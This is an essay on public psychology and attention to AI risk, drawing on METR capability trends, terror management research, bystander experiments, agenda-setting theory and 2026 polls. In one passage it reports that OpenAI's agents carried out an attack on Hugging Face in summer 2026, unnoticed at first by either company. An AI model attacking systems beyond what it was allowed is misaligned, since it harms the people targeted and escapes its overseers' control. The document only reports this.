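The time horizons are also imprecise because they rely partly on estimates of how long people take. When METR updated its tests in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The doubling time is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger called ErnestScribbler, found that errors in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by at most 10 per cent.

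A person could reasonably doubt that AI will be doing 19-week projects in two years. But expecting linear progress instead means expecting the growth to slow immediately, which is also a bold forecast. Ruth has not forecast a slowdown. She has never seen METR's chart, and if she is like the people in the Covid experiments, she assumes that the next two years will bring about as much change as the last two.

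### How gradual change becomes normal

Even people who use AI all the time see its progress in small steps. If time horizons double every 131 days, this month's best model can handle tasks about 17 per cent longer than last month's. A user who gets used to each model and compares the next one only with it will see a series of modest improvements, even though they multiply to a factor of nearly 50 over two years.

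Climate researchers have studied this problem for longer. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, cite a survey that found many people in Florida could not detect the rise in temperatures over five years. Their view of the risk from climate change depended more on their politics and personal beliefs. Liu and colleagues asked whether a slow trend would seem larger if it were shown differently.

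Researchers told 799 Americans about an imaginary town where people skate on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over 80 years. The others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperature graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and people who saw the lake graph rated it at 7.5. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, though they had not seen any temperatures. When the graphs used records from real lakes, the average ratings were 6.7 for the temperature graph and 7.8 for the lake graph.

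A further experiment suggested why. Both graphs changed at a constant rate, but 73 per cent of the people who saw the lake graph thought they saw a sudden shift, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw the temperature graph. Temperatures go up and down from year to year, so a slow rise is easy to mistake for normal variation. A lake that used to freeze most winters and now rarely does seems to have changed suddenly. Sadness about the skating explains only part of the effect, because when the trend was clear, the labels "above 29°F" and "below 29°F" worked about as well as "froze" and "did not freeze".

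The equivalent for AI would be to replace METR's rising curve with the yearly answers to one yes-or-no question. For Ruth, the question might be whether AI could mark a set of mock exams as accurately as she does. The record would show a run of noes followed by a run of yeses. Liu and colleagues tested only climate data, so applying their result to AI is a guess. AI news already consists largely of yes-or-no firsts, such as the first computer to beat the world chess champion, and people have stayed calm through many of them. But each of those was a single event in a field most people don't follow, while the lake data was a long record of something the townspeople cared about.

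I also wouldn't expect much from it. The yes-or-no lake graph added about one point out of ten in a two-minute online study, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts. The graph also works partly by making people see a jump that never happened, so Liu and colleagues recommend showing the smooth graph next to it.

### What a user can see

Ruth's chatbot could already write decent chemistry questions two years ago. A far more capable model writes much the same questions, because a question about boiling points can only get so much better. She immediately notices when it gets a boiling point wrong, so she can easily see AI's remaining faults in chemistry, but she would find it hard to see its progress in anything else.

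Much of that progress has been in mathematics, computer security and long software tasks, which few people can judge. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers automatically. It is harder to use where success is slow to confirm or hard to define, as in choosing a new research direction. Most people would struggle to tell a difficult proof from an easy one, and Ruth never has to repair a large program, so her week would be the same even if AI became much better at both.

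People who can't judge such results themselves have to rely on experts, and the experts have disagreed in public. In September, Gebru and Bender (2026) wrote in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* that the summer's mathematical results were less original than they looked and that the hacking incidents were really failures of ordinary security. They were judging only that summer's results, and most readers could not check the mathematics. The claim about hacking is also hard for outsiders to assess, because an AI may be dangerously good at hacking even if the computers it broke into were badly protected.

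Many people hardly use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent used it daily. Someone who opens a chatbot in March and again in September might notice a big improvement, but only if they give it a difficult task both times. Daily users have more chances to notice, but someone who uses AI to shorten emails will learn little about whether it can do two days' worth of programming.

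AI does have some of the weaknesses that users notice. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An office worker who finds AI's advice bland has noticed the same weakness. Users are mistaken only if they conclude that AI is equally weak everywhere or has stopped improving. Specialists also find it difficult to keep track of AI's progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published by METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

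### Being alarmed in advance

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose gut feelings about AI lagged behind his considered view, thinks people can partly correct for this lag. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he describes how many people who were not worried about AI become worried after trying a new model. This happened to him too. He had expected the models of early 2023 to be good, but part of him was still surprised when he used one. He argues that if you can already tell that a stronger AI will alarm you, and you would trust that alarm, you should be more alarmed now.

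His example was GPT-6, which was still a distant prospect when he wrote and has since come out. Suppose you think there is an 80 per cent chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, at 10 per cent. Your figure today should be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each future is:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

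But the clever machine is only a phrase to you at the moment, so you may guess that it would raise your estimate to just 20 per cent:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

If you will jump to 50 per cent when you meet it, 18 per cent is too low by your own standards.

On Carlsmith's view, you can think you will probably become more worried, but you should not expect your estimate to rise on average. Someone who starts at 42 per cent has a four in five chance of going up by 8 points and a one in five chance of going down by 32, so the average change is zero. So you should never think there is more than a 50 per cent chance that your estimate will double, or more than a 10 per cent chance that it will grow tenfold. Ruth, whose estimate is one in ten, should give herself at most a 40 per cent chance of ever reaching one in four.

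He had broken the rule himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65 per cent. Together these meant that, if such AI did arrive, he would be about 92 per cent sure of avoiding catastrophe. But when he imagined facing billions of machines that could outthink him, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5 per cent estimate.

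The argument only works if the later fear deserves trust. In Carlsmith's example, someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once the plane is in the air, but has no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. A sceptic could say the same about AI, since a machine can be astonishing without being dangerous. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call.

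A sceptic can also be consistent in expecting to become a little more worried for a while. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. If you pass that point without seeing a sign, your chance of dying rises to 10 per cent, even though you will probably survive. Someone who thinks that powerful AI is likely but seldom deadly is in the same position. They can expect their worry to rise from 8 to 10 per cent as the AI arrives, but they can't consistently expect it to reach 50 per cent.

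Carlsmith's argument has less clear implications for people who never become alarmed. He admits that people sometimes react surprisingly little when something they feared arrives, because they are still living in the ordinary world, with ordinary problems like back pain. He thinks a calmer future self deserves as much trust as a frightened one. That seems right if the calm comes from new evidence, but not if it comes from getting used to AI. Americans' answers to Quinnipiac about whether AI would do more harm than good barely changed between March and September 2026, so many of them may never have the moment of alarm he describes. If Ruth expects to be as calm about the next model as she was about the last one, she has no reason, under his arithmetic, to change her estimate.

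## Why do people who know about the danger carry on as before?

Ruth heard a prime minister say on the car radio that humans must keep control of AI. She agreed with him, drove home and did her marking. Psychologists and sociologists have three main explanations for why people accept that a danger is serious but do nothing about it. People may push the thought away because it is unpleasant, they may see nothing useful to do, or they may take their cue from others who seem calm. All three can happen at once, and they lead to the same outward behaviour.

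### Pushing the thought away

According to terror management theory, which the psychologist Jeff Greenberg and his colleagues introduced in 1986, the knowledge that they will die would terrify people if they had no protection from it. They find protection in their culture, which gives life meaning and will outlast them, and in the feeling that they live up to its values. A reminder of death should therefore make people defend their culture and self-esteem more strongly.

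*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to explain why warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement. It argues that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but also makes them defensive, so they play down or reject the message. It also notes that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement.

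The low search numbers and the poor results of extinction messages in Trippenbach and colleagues' tests both fit the theory. But they also say that people struggle to grasp exponential growth and that nothing in most people's own lives resembles an AI takeover, and either obstacle would have the same effect. Yet some people heard the same warnings and devoted their careers to AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that these people are unusual and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. A simpler possibility is that the people who changed careers were able to work on the problem, as a frightened programmer can but a chemistry teacher can't.

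A more basic problem with the theory is that other researchers have struggled to repeat its main finding. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Greenberg and colleagues had some Americans write about their own death and others about watching television. Everyone then judged two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. Those who had written about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly than the others did.

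In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 laboratories repeated this with more than 2,200 people. About half followed a procedure that the organisers had worked out with several of the original authors, and the rest designed their own from the published article. The organisers wanted to learn whether expert advice makes a replication more likely to succeed, but they couldn't tell because neither group found the effect.

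Lakens (2022) gives the figures from the final analysis, which covered 1,550 people in 17 laboratories. People who had thought about death were more pro-American than the other group by an average of 0.07 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from −0.03 to 0.17. With a difference that size, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had thought about death would be the more pro-American about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if thinking about death had no effect. Lakens concludes that any effect is too small to matter.

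In 2020, Chatard, Hirschberger and one of the theory's founders, Pyszczynski, argued in reply that the organisers had not followed their own plan, which called for at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When the three kept only the studies that met this standard, they found the effect.

*Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* (Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues) then reanalysed the data under both sets of rules and many others. The strictest version of the defenders' rules left 225 people, about a tenth of the total, which was too few to settle anything. With nearly everyone included, the results were about ten times more probable if there was no effect than if every laboratory had the same positive one. Of the 45 ways of choosing whom to include, all but two gave evidence against the effect, and the two exceptions were weak. So the defenders may have been right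 about the plan, but that is not evidence for the effect.

One of the original researchers had also objected to the timing, because the laboratories collected their data in the months around Donald Trump's election in 2016. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect may appear only in some political climates. If so, it is a poor explanation for why people have stayed calm about AI through several different ones.

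One failed replication can't refute a theory with hundreds of published experiments behind it, but there have been others. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) pooled their own failed replications in *Not so terrifying after all* and found no effect distinguishable from zero. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review by Chen and colleagues of at least 643 studies, concludes that some of the effects are real, but that most of the studies were too small and many of the individual findings may be spurious. A long-standing critic of such research wrote in Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) that the same review may be "the nail in the coffin" for the theory.

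Whether people push thoughts of death away matters more for AI than whether such thoughts make them patriotic. Terror management researchers have often assumed that people suppress these thoughts at first, and that the thoughts return a few minutes later. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that researchers added this assumption after the fact, because the effects they were studying often appeared only after a delay.

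Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested the assumption with 3,447 students in 11 countries. The students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then read a short article about a renovated hotel before doing a word puzzle, while the others went straight to the puzzle. In one version, they filled in missing letters, and six of the 25 words could be completed as words about death. COFF_ _, for example, could become "coffee" or "coffin".

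Students who had written about death produced on average 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain. Among the students who wrote about death, those who went straight to the puzzle produced 0.2 more such words than those who read about the hotel first. If people suppressed thoughts of death, those who read about the hotel first should have produced more. The researchers collected the data during the Covid pandemic, when death was already on many people's minds, so the result might be different at another time. But it looks like ordinary forgetting, and Ruth may have stopped thinking about Burnham's warning because she had to find a parking space.

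### Not wanting to know

Other research gives better evidence that people avoid bad news. Each child of a person with Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease, has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether they have, but few people at risk take it before they have symptoms. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), by the economist Emily Oster and two medical researchers, found that untested people made major decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it chose differently.

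Ruth does something similar when she gives disaster a one in ten chance and keeps paying into her pension. If people can live with a one in two chance of a fatal disease by planning as if it were zero, her calm is not very surprising. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi reported in *The Ostrich Effect* (2009) that investors also avoid bad news, checking their portfolios less often when the market is falling.

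But a genetic test gives a definite answer, while one more article about AI will not tell Ruth whether the disaster is coming. She could skip it because it would frighten her or because she doesn't expect to learn much. The number of searches for "AI extinction" could be low for either reason.

If people are defending themselves against fear, we would also expect them to feel some fear first. But PauseAI, whose supporters spend a lot of time telling people about the danger, reports that most people start with ridicule, denial or disbelief, and that fear often comes only after they have thought about it for a long time. PauseAI still attributes much of this to the mind's defences against bad news. That is possible if people can sense that a thought will frighten them before they have it, but a simpler explanation is that the idea sounds silly to them at first.

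People are also more likely to avoid bad news when they have little control over what follows, according to a 2010 review of research on information avoidance by the psychologist Kate Sweeny and her colleagues. Some of the people who push AI out of their minds might therefore stop if they had a way to help.

### Nothing to do

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a theory of why frightening health campaigns sometimes change people's behaviour and sometimes make them stop listening. According to her extended parallel process model, people who hear a warning first judge the threat, meaning how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems serious enough, they also judge efficacy, meaning whether something can be done about it. To think so, they have to believe both that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out.

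Suppose that four of Ruth's colleagues hear Burnham's warning:

| | Thinks there is something useful to do | Thinks there is nothing useful to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a serious threat | Anna writes to her MP and joins a campaign | Ben turns off the radio and says Burnham only wants attention |
| Sees little threat | Carol would sign a petition if a friend asked her to | Dev forgets about it by lunchtime |

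Anna is frightened and believes governments respond to pressure, so she tries to reduce the danger. Witte calls this danger control. Ben is just as frightened, but he thinks nothing a teacher in Leeds does could affect companies in California. Because he sees no way to reduce the danger, he reduces his fear instead, by avoiding the subject or finding fault with the person who raised it. Witte calls this fear control. Carol and Dev aren't frightened. Carol thinks regulating AI would be easy and sensible, but not urgent, and Dev has no reason to think about it at all.

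Neither Ben nor Dev does anything about the danger, and a pollster who asked only about their priorities could not tell them apart. More information might get Dev's attention, but Ben would avoid it too.

Ruth is hard to place in the table. A one in ten chance of disaster is a serious threat, and she knows of nothing a chemistry teacher could do about it, which puts her with Ben. But she doesn't turn off the radio or attack Burnham's motives, and she feels no fear. A supporter of the model could say that she has controlled her fear so well that none is left, or that the threat never seemed serious to her. If both explanations fit the model, her calm is not evidence for it.

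The model has done better in health research. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, covering more than 27,000 people. The messages worked better when they also told people what to do, as Witte would expect. But the researchers found no conditions in which the messages backfired, even without such advice. So there is good evidence that efficacy helps people to act, but less for the claim that matters most here, that fear without efficacy drives people into denial.

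Most of these messages also recommended something that works, such as giving up smoking or getting a vaccine. There is no equivalent for AI. PauseAI suggests writing letters, going to protests and giving money, and promises that these have "a real impact". Ruth could reasonably doubt that her letter would make a difference, and the experts disagree on what governments should do, so she may be right that she can't do much.

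She isn't apathetic. She wrote to her MP twice this year about a bus route, which a council can change. Americans' resistance to data centres fits the same pattern, since residents can try to influence the local decision about a planned data centre. But a bus route and a data centre are much easier to picture than a loss of control over AI, so these examples can't show whether people act because they can do something or because they can see what is at stake.

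### Watching the others

In Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, 75 per cent of people who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 38 per cent of groups of three strangers and 10 per cent of people who sat with two calm actors. If each stranger had been as likely to act as a person alone, at least one of the three would have reported the smoke in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98), not 38 per cent.

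The 38 per cent represents three of only eight groups of strangers. Groups were also slower to notice the smoke, taking more than 20 seconds before anyone saw it, compared with about 5 seconds for people on their own, according to a textbook chapter from CNM, a college in New Mexico. Psychologists explain the rest of the difference mainly by pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone is unsure, looks to the others for guidance, and mistakes their uncertainty for calm.

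Darley and Latané also found that people leave a problem to others even when they can't see each other. In another experiment, students talked over an intercom and heard one of the speakers apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who thought there were four. Each student sat in a separate room, so a calm face could not have misled them. Those who didn't go for help presumably assumed somebody else would deal with it, much as many people assume somebody competent is dealing with AI.

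These results have held up better than those of terror management theory. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others makes people less likely to help. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, probably because people recognise a dangerous emergency more quickly. AI is not as clearly an emergency, so it may be more like the smoke than a fight in the street.

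Group loyalty also affects whether people help. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes an experiment in which Manchester United supporters saw a jogger fall over. They were more likely to help if he wore a United shirt than a Liverpool shirt. In a second experiment, the researchers first got the supporters to think of themselves as football fans in general, and the supporters then helped the Liverpool fan just as readily. Extinction would affect everyone, which might make it easier to see as a shared problem, but AI companies and governments often present AI as a race against rivals.

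### No fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the smoke experiment to argue against waiting for a clear sign that AI has become dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, and that he couldn't remember an alarm that had turned out to mean a real fire. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will leave the building when an alarm rings. If they hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, the alarm should make them hesitate even more.

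Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. An alarm solves this by creating common knowledge, which means everyone knows about the danger, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, so nobody has to be the first to look scared. He thought that no event would do this for AI before it was too late, so people waiting for permission to worry would never get it.

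One reader answered that people leave when the alarm rings because schools have drilled them to do it since childhood. Grace (2021) went further, doubting that alarms work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly been unwilling to leave before finishing their meals or paying the bill. Grace was not sure how well the evidence supported this explanation.

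Grace accepted that embarrassment slows people down, but did not think it paralyses them. People usually become concerned about a danger gradually, as evidence builds up and a few risk looking silly, which makes it easier for others to do the same. On this view, no alarm is needed, and the important thing is how quickly concern spreads.

Events since then have mostly supported Grace's view. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying it was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit being worried, and when a reporter first raised the risk of extinction at the White House, people laughed. By the autumn of 2026, heads of the largest AI companies had called for a slower pace and a prime minister had spoken of a tipping point. Nearly three-quarters of Americans tell pollsters they are concerned, so an ordinary person probably no longer needs courage to say that AI is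 dangerous.

Embarrassment is also a poor explanation for people's survey answers. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans to name the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, they could have written "AI" without anyone they knew finding out. Only 2 per cent named technology or AI. If people were hiding their alarm only to save face, they should have been more open there.

People who feel no embarrassment can still take their cue from others, because they may sincerely conclude from everyone's behaviour that there is no emergency. They would still believe this when answering a private survey. AI companies warn of catastrophe and release new models a few weeks later, as if an actor in the smoke experiment had said, "That looks like smoke, and it could kill us all," and then gone back to the questionnaire. The companies may have good reasons, such as the fear that a less careful rival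 would get ahead, but someone who judges by what people do could reasonably decide that the danger is not real.

### A town that knew

The sociologist Kari Norgaard saw something similar in a whole community. In *Living in Denial* (2011), she describes a winter she spent in a small town in western Norway, which she calls Bygdaby. The snow came very late that year, the ski slopes had to open with artificial snow, and the lake did not freeze hard enough for ice fishing. People knew about climate change and readily connected it with the weather. They shook their heads about it in small talk, then changed the subject. It hardly came up in local politics, and almost nobody did anything about it.

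In interviews, people told Norgaard that they feared for the future, felt helpless, and felt guilty because Norway had grown rich on oil. She argued that they kept these feelings at a distance together, by following unwritten rules about what to talk about and where. Political meetings were for local problems that the town could solve, and teachers thought they should give their pupils hope. Raising climate change would have spoiled the occasion, so people avoided it without being told to.

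Ruth's staff room probably has rules like these. If she said over coffee that there was a one in ten chance of disaster, her colleagues might agree, but somebody would soon make a joke and ask about the timetable. She wouldn't say it to a class of fourteen-year-olds. So each teacher could go years without finding out what the others think.

Norgaard's account uses all three explanations: the thought was unpleasant, people felt helpless, and they followed one another's lead. This makes it believable, but it also means her fieldwork can't show which mattered most. She studied only one town and had no similar town where people did talk about the climate to compare it with. Ruth also has no equivalent of Norway's oil money to feel guilty about.

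Norgaard drew on another sociologist, Stanley Cohen, who studied how people and governments respond to torture and massacres. In *States of Denial* (2001), Cohen distinguished three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people say the event did not happen. In interpretive denial, they admit the facts but give them a milder meaning, as when an official calls torture "moderate physical pressure". In implicatory denial, they accept the facts and their meaning, but not the implications for their own lives. The people of Bygdaby were mostly in implicatory denial, and Ruth seems to be too.

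Cohen's other two kinds of denial are harder to apply to AI. He was writing about atrocities that had already taken place, so people who denied them were wrong. A catastrophe caused by AI is only forecast, and someone who rejects the forecast may be right. When Gebru and Bender said that the summer's hacking incidents were failures of ordinary security, they accepted the facts and gave them a milder meaning. To call this interpretive denial, we would first have to show that their interpretation was mistaken. Even implicatory denial involves ignoring some implication, and it isn't obvious what a chemistry teacher should do about a one in ten chance of disaster.

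### What people think other people think

If silence misleads people about one another, they should underestimate how many others share their concern. Americans do this with climate change. *Americans experience a false social reality* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found that 66 to 80 per cent of Americans supported major climate policies, but that people guessed only about 37 to 43 per cent did. A supporter could easily believe that most of the country disagreed.

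Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans what they think about AI, but don't seem to have asked them to guess how many other Americans worry that it could threaten human survival. The true figure is around 73 per cent, according to Quinnipiac's poll. If the average guess were 40 per cent, people's silence would be hiding a lot of concern. But the guess could also be too high, because the news has been full of warnings and people tend to think the media affect others more than themselves.

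### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could test whether people push the thought of AI's risks away by offering them a free, short briefing on those risks and recording who turns it down. They would also need to offer a briefing on something equally technical but harmless, such as the electricity grid, since many people would find both boring. If people do push the thought away, those who believe a disaster is likely should be especially keen to avoid the AI briefing. People who carry on because they see nothing they can do, or because they follow the crowd, have no particular reason to avoid it.

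To test whether efficacy matters, researchers could give everyone the same briefing and tell half of them about a ten-minute action that would plausibly help. A rise in the number who act would not be enough to show that it does, because some people will do any small favour a researcher suggests. Witte's model also predicts that people who were not told of an action will be more inclined to dismiss the danger afterwards, and that this difference will be largest among those whom the briefing frightened most.

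If people take their cue from others, telling them how many others are worried should make them more likely to act, particularly if they had guessed too low. Researchers could test this by checking a week later whether participants had mentioned AI to a friend or colleague. They could also have some participants choose an action in private and others in front of a group. If embarrassment holds people back, they should do more in private, whereas people who have sincerely concluded that there is no emergency should do equally little in both settings.

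Researchers could also find out what people feel in the hours after a warning by sending a few short questions to their phones through the day. Someone who pushes the thought away should report a brief rise in fear and then turn to thinking about something else. If Ruth reports no rise, and none of the other experiments changes what she does, she may have no attention to spare while her father keeps leaving the gas on.

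## What decides how much public attention AI gets?

People, newspapers and parliaments can each deal with only so many issues at once. Since the early 1970s, researchers have studied why some issues gain public attention and then lose it, often while the problem hardly changes. Their theories differ, but none of them treats the size of a danger as the main reason.

### Why issues rise and fall

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts and campaigners care about a problem. Then something alarms the public, and people demand action, confident that the government can fix the problem without much sacrifice. Later they learn what sacrifices a solution would require and who would have to make them. Their interest fades, although it may revive from time to time. The laws and agencies that politicians created when interest was highest usually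 survive.

Downs thought attention rises and falls this way for problems that hurt only a minority, that come from arrangements which benefit many people or a powerful few, and that soon stop being exciting. AI has seriously harmed few people so far, and many people find it useful. But companies keep releasing surprising new models, so it may stay exciting. On Downs's theory, alarm about AI should fade once people see what they would give up by slowing it down, and might then return. But he gave no timetable, so almost any rise and fall can be made to fit his cycle afterwards.

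In 1988, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that issues compete for limited space rather than pass through fixed stages. A newspaper has only so many columns and a committee can hold only so many hearings, so one issue usually gains space at the expense of others. Dramatic and new problems get more space, as do those that powerful groups want to discuss, while repetition bores people. A warning about extinction from AI therefore has to compete with that week's war news, and the tenth such warning will get less space than the first.

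Agenda-setting is the influence of the news on which issues people consider important. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. Their answers matched the emphasis in the news almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. Editors might have been covering what voters already cared about, but Shanto Iyengar and his colleagues later found that the news can also change people's priorities. They showed people a week of television news that they had secretly edited, and viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in America's defences came to think defence more important. Heavy coverage of AI should therefore make people consider it a more important issue, even if they don't come to think it any more dangerous.

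The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw public and political attention to an issue. By his definition, they are also rare and harmful, and the public learns of them at about the same time as policymakers. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended years of deadlock in Congress, which passed a law on oil pollution in 1990. Birkland found that hurricanes had much less effect on policy, partly because no organised group was ready to use them to demand change.

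The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was a weak focusing event by this standard. It did little damage and left nothing to film. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), neither OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, nor Hugging Face knew about it at first. The public heard about it later, from companies and experts who had to explain why it mattered.

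### Is worry limited?

In a 2006 paper on why global warming did not scare people, Elke Weber suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry". As they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others, even if those are as serious as before. If this is right, Americans who are anxious about the war with Iran and the price of food may have little worry left for AI.

Covid-19 gave almost everyone something new to worry about, which made it a good test of whether new worries displace old ones. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and people even rated it a bigger threat than Covid. But large climate protests took place in 2019, so concern could have risen later that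 year and fallen back during the pandemic without either survey detecting it.

*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites other evidence that worry about the climate, online discussion of it and attention to news about it did fall during the pandemic. It also cites evidence that climate worry falls during armed conflicts, but it calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

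Some of the disagreement may come from treating worry and attention as the same thing. In 2023 Matthew Sisco, Weber and others reported that worry about Covid had not displaced worry about the climate, but that attention to one seemed to reduce attention to the other. This makes sense, because time spent reading about a virus can't be spent reading about the climate, while a person can worry about both.

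Suppose Ruth rates her worry about her father at 9 out of 10, the health service at 8 and AI at 3. After Burnham's warning, her worry about AI rises to 6 and the others stay the same. She is now more worried overall, but AI is still third, so a pollster who asked only for her top issue would record no change.

Most American voters rank other issues above AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day in November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. The remaining three in ten or so were split among the war, healthcare, immigration, AI and everything else.

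### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Critics of talk about extinction have argued that it draws attention away from other dangers of AI. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, describes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday and deal with the harm AI was already doing. If attention to AI is limited, headlines about extinction could reduce concern about biased software or disinformation.

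*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain that tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw concern away from present harms. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms. In every case, people were much more concerned about present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

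This is strong evidence about how a few headlines affect one person's concerns. But participants could worry about both dangers without giving anything up, whereas a minister who spends a week on one bill can't spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes this point and says the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

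*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at the wider record and found that attention to present harms had not decreased as talk of extinction grew, and in some cases had increased. That fits a period in which AI as a whole was getting more attention. If that total stopped growing, conflict between the two topics would be harder to avoid.

### From ChatGPT to the chatbot lawsuits

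The year 2023 is a good test of whether warnings from prominent people are enough to hold the public's attention. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

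Yet few people searched for "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The best-known was the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI.

Unlike the warnings, Raine's death involved a victim with a name and a face, a loss any parent could imagine, and a lawsuit that gave reporters a story to follow. It also concerned chatbots that talk to children, which regulators could do something about. The death seems to have had an effect similar to that of a focusing event, though it doesn't meet Birkland's strict definition because the public learned of it months after it happened.

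The search figures are weak evidence, though. Google reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so "close to zero" may still mean many people. Someone who had just read the 2023 statement might have searched for "will AI kill us" rather than "AI extinction". The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI began to apply in August 2025, which could account for some of the searches about regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting public involvement.

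### What changed in 2026

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The alarm in 2023, the year of the open letters, and the two calmer years that followed look like Downs's cycle, but most of the alarm had returned by 2026.

Young adults began to grow more negative about AI while the country as a whole was still becoming less worried. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share who saw more harm than good was 30 per cent in 2023, 27 per cent in 2024, 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026. Jobs may be part of the reason, since the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in the last year.

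Warnings about AI reached most Americans in September 2026, when AI companies called for slower development and a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could become an existential threat. Of the Americans polled by Reuters and Ipsos that month, 69 per cent had followed the news about the companies' calls. The share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points, so chance alone could explain the rise.

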